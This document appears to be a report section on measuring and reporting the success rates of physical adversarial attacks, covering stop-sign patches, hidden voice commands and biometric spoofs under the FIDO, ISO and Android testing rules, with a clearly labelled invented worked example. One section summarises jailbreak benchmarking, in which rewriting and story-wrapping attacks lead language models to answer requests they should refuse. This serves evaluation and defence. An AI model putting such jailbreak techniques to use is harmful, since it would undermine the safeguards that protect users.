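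If one attack does at least as well as another in every condition, its average will be at least as high no matter how the conditions are weighted. White paper nearly met this standard against the ImageNet (O) patch. It did worse in only one of 20 conditions, so only an average dominated by that condition would reverse their order.

An average can also understate the danger if the attacker can choose the conditions. ImageNet (O) had the lowest average score of the four patches, but it scored 0.97 at 20 inches. Someone who could keep the vase at that distance would have little reason to look for a better patch, although white paper scored 0.94 there. On the road, an attacker can choose a sign just after a bend, where drivers see it only from the last 20 metres. Patch B would then hide the sign in 60% of images and patch A in 30%, whatever their averages over a longer approach.

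Choosing the viewpoint has limited benefit for an attacker. The highest rate on a large map of success rates is partly due to luck, as it was for the best of Yakura and Sakuma's 500 candidates. The attacker also can't keep an approaching car in the far stretch, where patch A works best.

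## What should a report of a success rate contain?

Laboratories that certify fingerprint readers, face recognition and voice locks already have rules for counting physical attacks. Their testers use spoofs, or fakes, such as a gelatine finger, a printed photograph or a recording of the owner's voice. A spoof, like an attack signal, can succeed on one try and fail on the next. The main international standard for these tests is ISO/IEC 30107-3, now in its second edition (ISO, 2023). Detailed public rules appear in the certification programme of the FIDO Alliance, an industry group for secure login, and in the requirements for Android phones.

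### How laboratories count fake fingers and faces

The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025) distinguishes an attempt from a transaction. An attempt is one capture of a finger, face or voice. A transaction consists of one or more attempts and ends when the product accepts or rejects the person. The success rate is calculated per transaction. The tester presents the spoof until the product accepts it or the attempts run out, so each transaction is an any-of-k test. The manufacturer, not the experimenter, sets k, the maximum number of attempts.

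FIDO groups spoofs into types by how people make them, so gelatine fingers from two recipes count as two types. The laboratory chooses 14 types, six at Level A and eight at Level B. A layperson can make a Level A spoof within a day using standard equipment, while a Level B spoof may take up to a week, some skill or special equipment. For each type, the laboratory makes one spoof of each of 15 people and presents it in ten transactions, which gives 150 transactions per type and 2,100 overall. A product must meet the limit for every type, so good results for 13 types can't make up for a bad result for the other one. The stricter grade allows a product to accept at most 10 of the 150 for each type (7%), and the more lenient grade allows 22 (15%).

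The ISO standard also lets the worst type represent a product's weakness. The English text of *ČSN ISO/IEC 30107-3* (2024), from nlfnorm.cz, explains that an attacker would use whichever type within their means is most likely to work. Attackers may also have types that nobody tested. The standard adds that attackers who choose at random, or choose whatever is easiest to make, would succeed less often than this figure suggests.

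Within each type, FIDO still uses an average. Suppose one fake finger works in all ten of its transactions and the other 14 never work. The product passes, having accepted 10 of 150 transactions, although one of the 15 people has no protection from that type of spoof. A separate security evaluation described in the ISO text would catch this, because the evaluator looks for a "golden fake" that works repeatedly, and one such fake is enough to fail a product that did well on average.

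The pass mark also doesn't account for uncertainty. Even if all 150 transactions were independent, 10 successes would be compatible with a true rate of 4% to 12%. FIDO accounts for uncertainty better when it measures ordinary errors, such as rejecting the rightful owner. A computer draws people at random from the test group, allowing repeats, then draws from each person's transactions and calculates the error rate. It does this at least 1,000 times, and the upper limit of an 80% confidence interval has to meet the requirement. Drawing people first accounts for the clustering of transactions by person.

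Android's *Measure biometric unlock security* separates the search for a weakness from its measurement. For face recognition, the tester first moves the spoof around the phone in steps of 10 degrees to find the position where it works most reliably. The tester then makes at least ten new tries at that position for each of at least ten people, and only these tries count toward the success rate.

The two schemes treat tries that get no response differently. If a product fails to capture anything from a spoof, FIDO counts the try as a failed attack, while Android leaves it out of the calculation. Suppose a tester presents a spoof 150 times, and the product accepts it 10 times and gives no response 50 times. The rate is 10 of 150 (7%) under FIDO's rule and 10 of 100 (10%) under Android's. If the limit were 7%, the product would pass only under FIDO's rule.

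### Which rules would suit speech and vehicles?

A speech experiment could adopt several of these rules almost unchanged. Each try needs a fixed beginning and end, for instance from the start of playback until ten seconds after it. If the device does not react, the play should count as a failure, since silence doesn't help the attacker. FIDO treats each make and model of loudspeaker as a separate type of voice attack, which makes sense given how differently three loudspeakers performed in the meeting room Cheng and colleagues used. FIDO laboratories also check that each spoof is a good copy before they test it. Testing a signal as a file before playing it aloud serves the same purpose, as long as the report states how many signals failed.

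The ISO standard requires laboratories to report both how often a product accepts spoofs and how often it rejects its rightful owner. To show why, it compares two settings of one system. One accepts no spoofs but rejects the owner 65% of the time, and the other accepts 41% of spoofs but rejects the owner only 1% of the time. For speech, the plain-speech control provides the equivalent of the owner rejection rate.

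Other rules depend on features that speech and vehicle attacks lack. FIDO can require test subjects who match the market in age and gender, but nobody knows what mix of rooms or roads would be representative. A fake finger touches the sensor, so the surroundings matter much less than they do for a loudspeaker across a room. Android's search for the weakest position makes sense when the attacker holds the phone, but an attacker can't keep an approaching car at one distance. A vehicle test also has to record how long an error lasts, which an accept-or-reject result doesn't include.

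The pass mark of 7% would not suit other systems either. A phone may allow five failed transactions and then ask for a PIN, which limits an attacker with a 7% chance per transaction to about a 30% chance overall. A smart speaker may set no such limit, and every car that passes a patched stop sign gives the attacker another attempt.

Neighbouring fields have not settled on common measures. In *Security and Privacy of Foundation-Model-Powered Robots*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) reviewed 96 papers, a collection they updated in June 2026, and included limits in how researchers evaluate attacks in their list of open problems. They rated how well each attack worked under its own paper's test conditions, which suggests but does not prove that no common scale was available.

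Using standard files and models does not guarantee comparable results, even for purely digital attacks. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) scored attacks on image classifiers by how close they came to the best known result. One attack scored 90.9% with code from one software library and 26% with code from another. A report should therefore name the version of the attack code as well as the target.

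### Count every try, and give the baseline as many

Advice on counting tries comes from research on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a language model answer requests it should refuse. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight attacks on three models with 50 requests. It counted a request as a success if any of the allowed responses met the criterion, so the success rate depended heavily on the number of responses allowed.

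On one model, an attack that rewrites the request succeeded on 64% of requests, and one that wraps the request in a story succeeded on 32%. The rewriting attack could generate up to 25 responses per request, while the story attack had only one. When both were limited to at most five, the story attack succeeded on 66% of requests and the rewriting attack on 16%. The change also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

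Even unmodified requests succeed more often with more tries. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues tested 50 of them on Llama 2, an older open model. With one response each, none succeeded according to the strictest of the team's three judging methods for this test. With 100 responses each, half did. An attack that also succeeded on half the requests with 100 tries each would have added nothing, even though it would look impressive beside the one-try baseline of zero. The team therefore recommends giving the unmodified request as many tries as the attack. This also gives the baseline as many chances of a judging mistake. Such mistakes add up over many tries, as a voice assistant's accidental activations do.

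The team also recommends stating the stopping rule and keeping the outcome for each request, so that readers can see which requests succeed without an attack. The equivalent for speech is a table with the result for every signal in every room. Reports under the ISO standard should similarly give counts by type of spoof, by test subject and by the person whom the spoof copies.

### A worked report with invented data

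All the figures in this example are invented. A team hides the command "turn off the light" in ten songs and tests the resulting files directly on a smart speaker's recogniser. Two fail, and the team plays the other eight, A to H, in a bedroom, an office and a meeting room. In each room, the loudspeaker stands one metre from the device and plays each song ten times at 65 decibels. A play succeeds if the light goes off within ten seconds. The team completes all ten plays regardless of the results, and records the date, the loudspeaker model and the device's software version.

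| Signal | Bedroom, of 10 | Office, of 10 | Meeting room, of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 6 | 1 |
| B | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| C | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| D | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| E | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| F | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| G | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| H | 0 | 0 | 0 |

As baselines, the team plays the eight unaltered songs as often as the attack signals and plays the plain spoken command 20 times in each room. The next table summarises the results.

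| Measure | Bedroom | Office | Meeting room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful plays (per-run rate) | 28 of 80 (35%) | 16 of 80 (20%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |
| Signals that worked at least once | 7 of 8 (88%) | 6 of 8 (75%) | 3 of 8 (38%) |
| Signals that worked at least nine times | 1 of 8 (13%) | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Any-of-five success, average over signals | 74% | 58% | 22% |
| Unaltered songs, successful plays | 0 of 80 | 1 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
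| Plain command, successful plays | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 12 of 20 |

The any-of-five rate comes directly from the counts. For a signal that worked on x of its ten plays, it is the chance that five of those plays, picked at random, include at least one success:

any-of-five success = 1 − C(10 − x, 5) / C(10, 5)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b plays from a. A signal with one success scores 50%, because that play is among the chosen five half the time. The average over all 24 combinations of signal and room is 51%. Putting the overall per-run rate of 20% into the formula for independent tries would give a higher figure, 67%, because that formula assumes the same rate for every combination.

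The baselines affect how the results should be interpreted. One unaltered song turned off the light once in the office, so one of the eight songs there meets the "at least once" standard without any attack. A team that played each song only once per room would probably have missed this. The plain command worked on only 60% of plays in the meeting room, which explains some of the attack's failures there, but not all of them, because the attack's rate fell by six sevenths between the bedroom and the meeting room, while the plain command's fell by only two fifths.

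To account for clustering, the team can calculate the interval by treating each signal's rate over its 30 plays as one observation. The eight rates run from 0% for H to 53% for A, with an average of 20% and a standard error of 5.9 percentage points. With eight observations, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.36 instead of 1.96, so the interval is 6% to 34%. Treating the 240 plays as independent would give 15% to 26%, which is far too narrow.

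The wider interval applies only to other signals made the same way and played in these three rooms. The same calculation with the three room rates gives an interval from below zero to 57%, so we can infer very little about a fourth room.

The team could truthfully report that its attack succeeds on 20% of plays (48 of 240), or on up to 90% (signal A in the bedroom, the best of 24 results). It could also report that 88% of its signals work, if one success is enough, or that 13% do, if a signal must succeed nine times out of ten in some room. If it counted commands, the rate would be 100%, because it tried only one command and that command worked.

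Averaging within a type, as FIDO does, would give the 20% figure, since all eight signals come from the same method. An evaluator looking for a golden fake would care about signal A. Because the team picked A for its results, the team should play A again before making any claim about it. If 24 of 30 new plays succeed, the team can report a success rate of 80% for that signal in that bedroom, with an interval of 63% to 90%.

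A short summary could then give both results: "Eight signals succeeded on 20% of plays across three rooms (5% to 35% by room). The best signal succeeded on 24 of 30 new plays in the bedroom." It should add that two of the ten signals failed when tested as files, so they were never played in a room. Counting those two as failures on every play would lower the overall rate to 16%.

### Is fuller reporting worth the cost?

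Physical tests are slow, so researchers may reasonably object to rules that require more tests. Android estimates that, at 30 seconds per try, measuring a spoof's success rate to within 5 percentage points takes 32 hours, and measuring it to within 1 point takes 800 hours. According to iBeta's *ISO PAD and FIDO Testing Comparison 2022* (2022), a sheet from a testing laboratory, one of its more demanding spoof tests takes six to eight weeks and includes 750 presentations.

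These figures overstate how long the tries need to take. Android's 32 hours cover 385 tries for each of ten people, the number needed if the true rate is 50%. Near Android's limit of 7%, about 100 independent tries in total would give the same margin, and at 30 seconds each they would take 50 minutes. At the same pace, iBeta's 750 presentations would take just over six hours, so most of the six to eight weeks must go to other work, such as making the spoofs.

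The invented speech experiment has 570 plays, including its baselines and the replay of signal A. At about 13 seconds per play, the pace of Yakura and Sakuma's experiment, they would take roughly two hours, plus the time to move between rooms. Vehicle tests take much longer per run, since Wang and colleagues needed over two hours per car to drive past each sign three times. But most of the improvement in the worked report comes from publishing results that the team already has. A table of 24 numbers requires no extra plays, and a team that can do only three runs can still publish every outcome.

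A more serious objection is that full details may help attackers. They could use a table of results to choose the best room and distance to start with, and the signals themselves could work on other people's devices. The ISO standard addresses this problem by allowing public summaries to leave out or generalise sensitive information.

Researchers can publish outcomes without publishing the attack signals. Knowing that signal A worked on nine of ten plays in a bedroom is of little use to someone who doesn't have signal A. But outsiders then can't repeat the experiment. Researchers could reduce this problem by sharing the signals privately with the manufacturer and with another laboratory, which could publish its own counts.

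FIDO already has a similar arrangement. Laboratories send their recipes for spoofs to FIDO's secretariat, which checks that different laboratories use roughly equivalent ones. Laboratories also log the time, the tester, and the expected and actual outcomes of every try, and FIDO can ask to see the log. Researchers should not copy FIDO's rule that only the manufacturer may share the laboratory's report with anyone else. That rule may be acceptable for certification, but it would leave the public with little more than a grade.

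Product updates can also make a careful result obsolete. Biometric Update's *Many smartphones don't detect face biometrics spoofs or properly warn consumers* reports that the consumer organisation Which? has tested 208 phones since October 2022 and fooled 133 of them with printed photographs. Samsung's Galaxy S25 lacked adequate protection but the S26 had it, so a statement about "Samsung phones" would be wrong for one of the two.

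The product may soon change, which is a good reason not to spend weeks measuring a very precise rate. It is also a reason to record the version and the result for each signal. Suppose that the rate in the invented bedroom falls from 35% to 24% after an update. If signal A has dropped from nine successes to none and the others have not changed, the manufacturer may have blocked that signal and left the method intact, which the two overall rates alone could not show.

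### Rating the effort as well as the success

A security team cannot decide which attacks to deal with first from a success rate alone. In *Exploring the Feasibility of Physical Adversarial Attacks*, Hamon and Junklewitz (2023), of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describe risk as the likelihood of an event multiplied by its impact. They treat an attack's feasibility as one input to its likelihood, and consider whether someone can reproduce the attack from the published description or code and whether an attacker could apply it in real conditions. They note that there is often too little data to calculate the risk as a number.

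The ISO standard describes a rating scheme from a European project called BEAT, which gives points for factors such as time, expertise, knowledge of the product, access to it and the success rate. The scheme rates the effort of developing an attack separately from the effort of using it. This distinction matters for speech, because an expert may need days to compute a signal that anyone can then play from a phone.

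A rating can't replace the counts, because it is based partly on the success rate and can hide differences in it. An attack that is easy but rarely works and one that is difficult but nearly always works may both be rated "moderate". The easy attack is more dangerous where nobody notices failures, and the difficult one is more dangerous where the attacker gets only one try. A report that gives the counts, the number of tries and the effort lets readers judge which attack is more dangerous in their own situation.

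Ratings also go out of date. FIDO assigns an attack to Level C if it needs an expert, even if the equipment is ordinary, and the certification tests cover only Levels A and B. Computed attack audio would probably start at Level C. If someone published easy-to-use code, a person with moderate skill could make the same signals within a week, and the attack would move to Level B with no change in its success rate.
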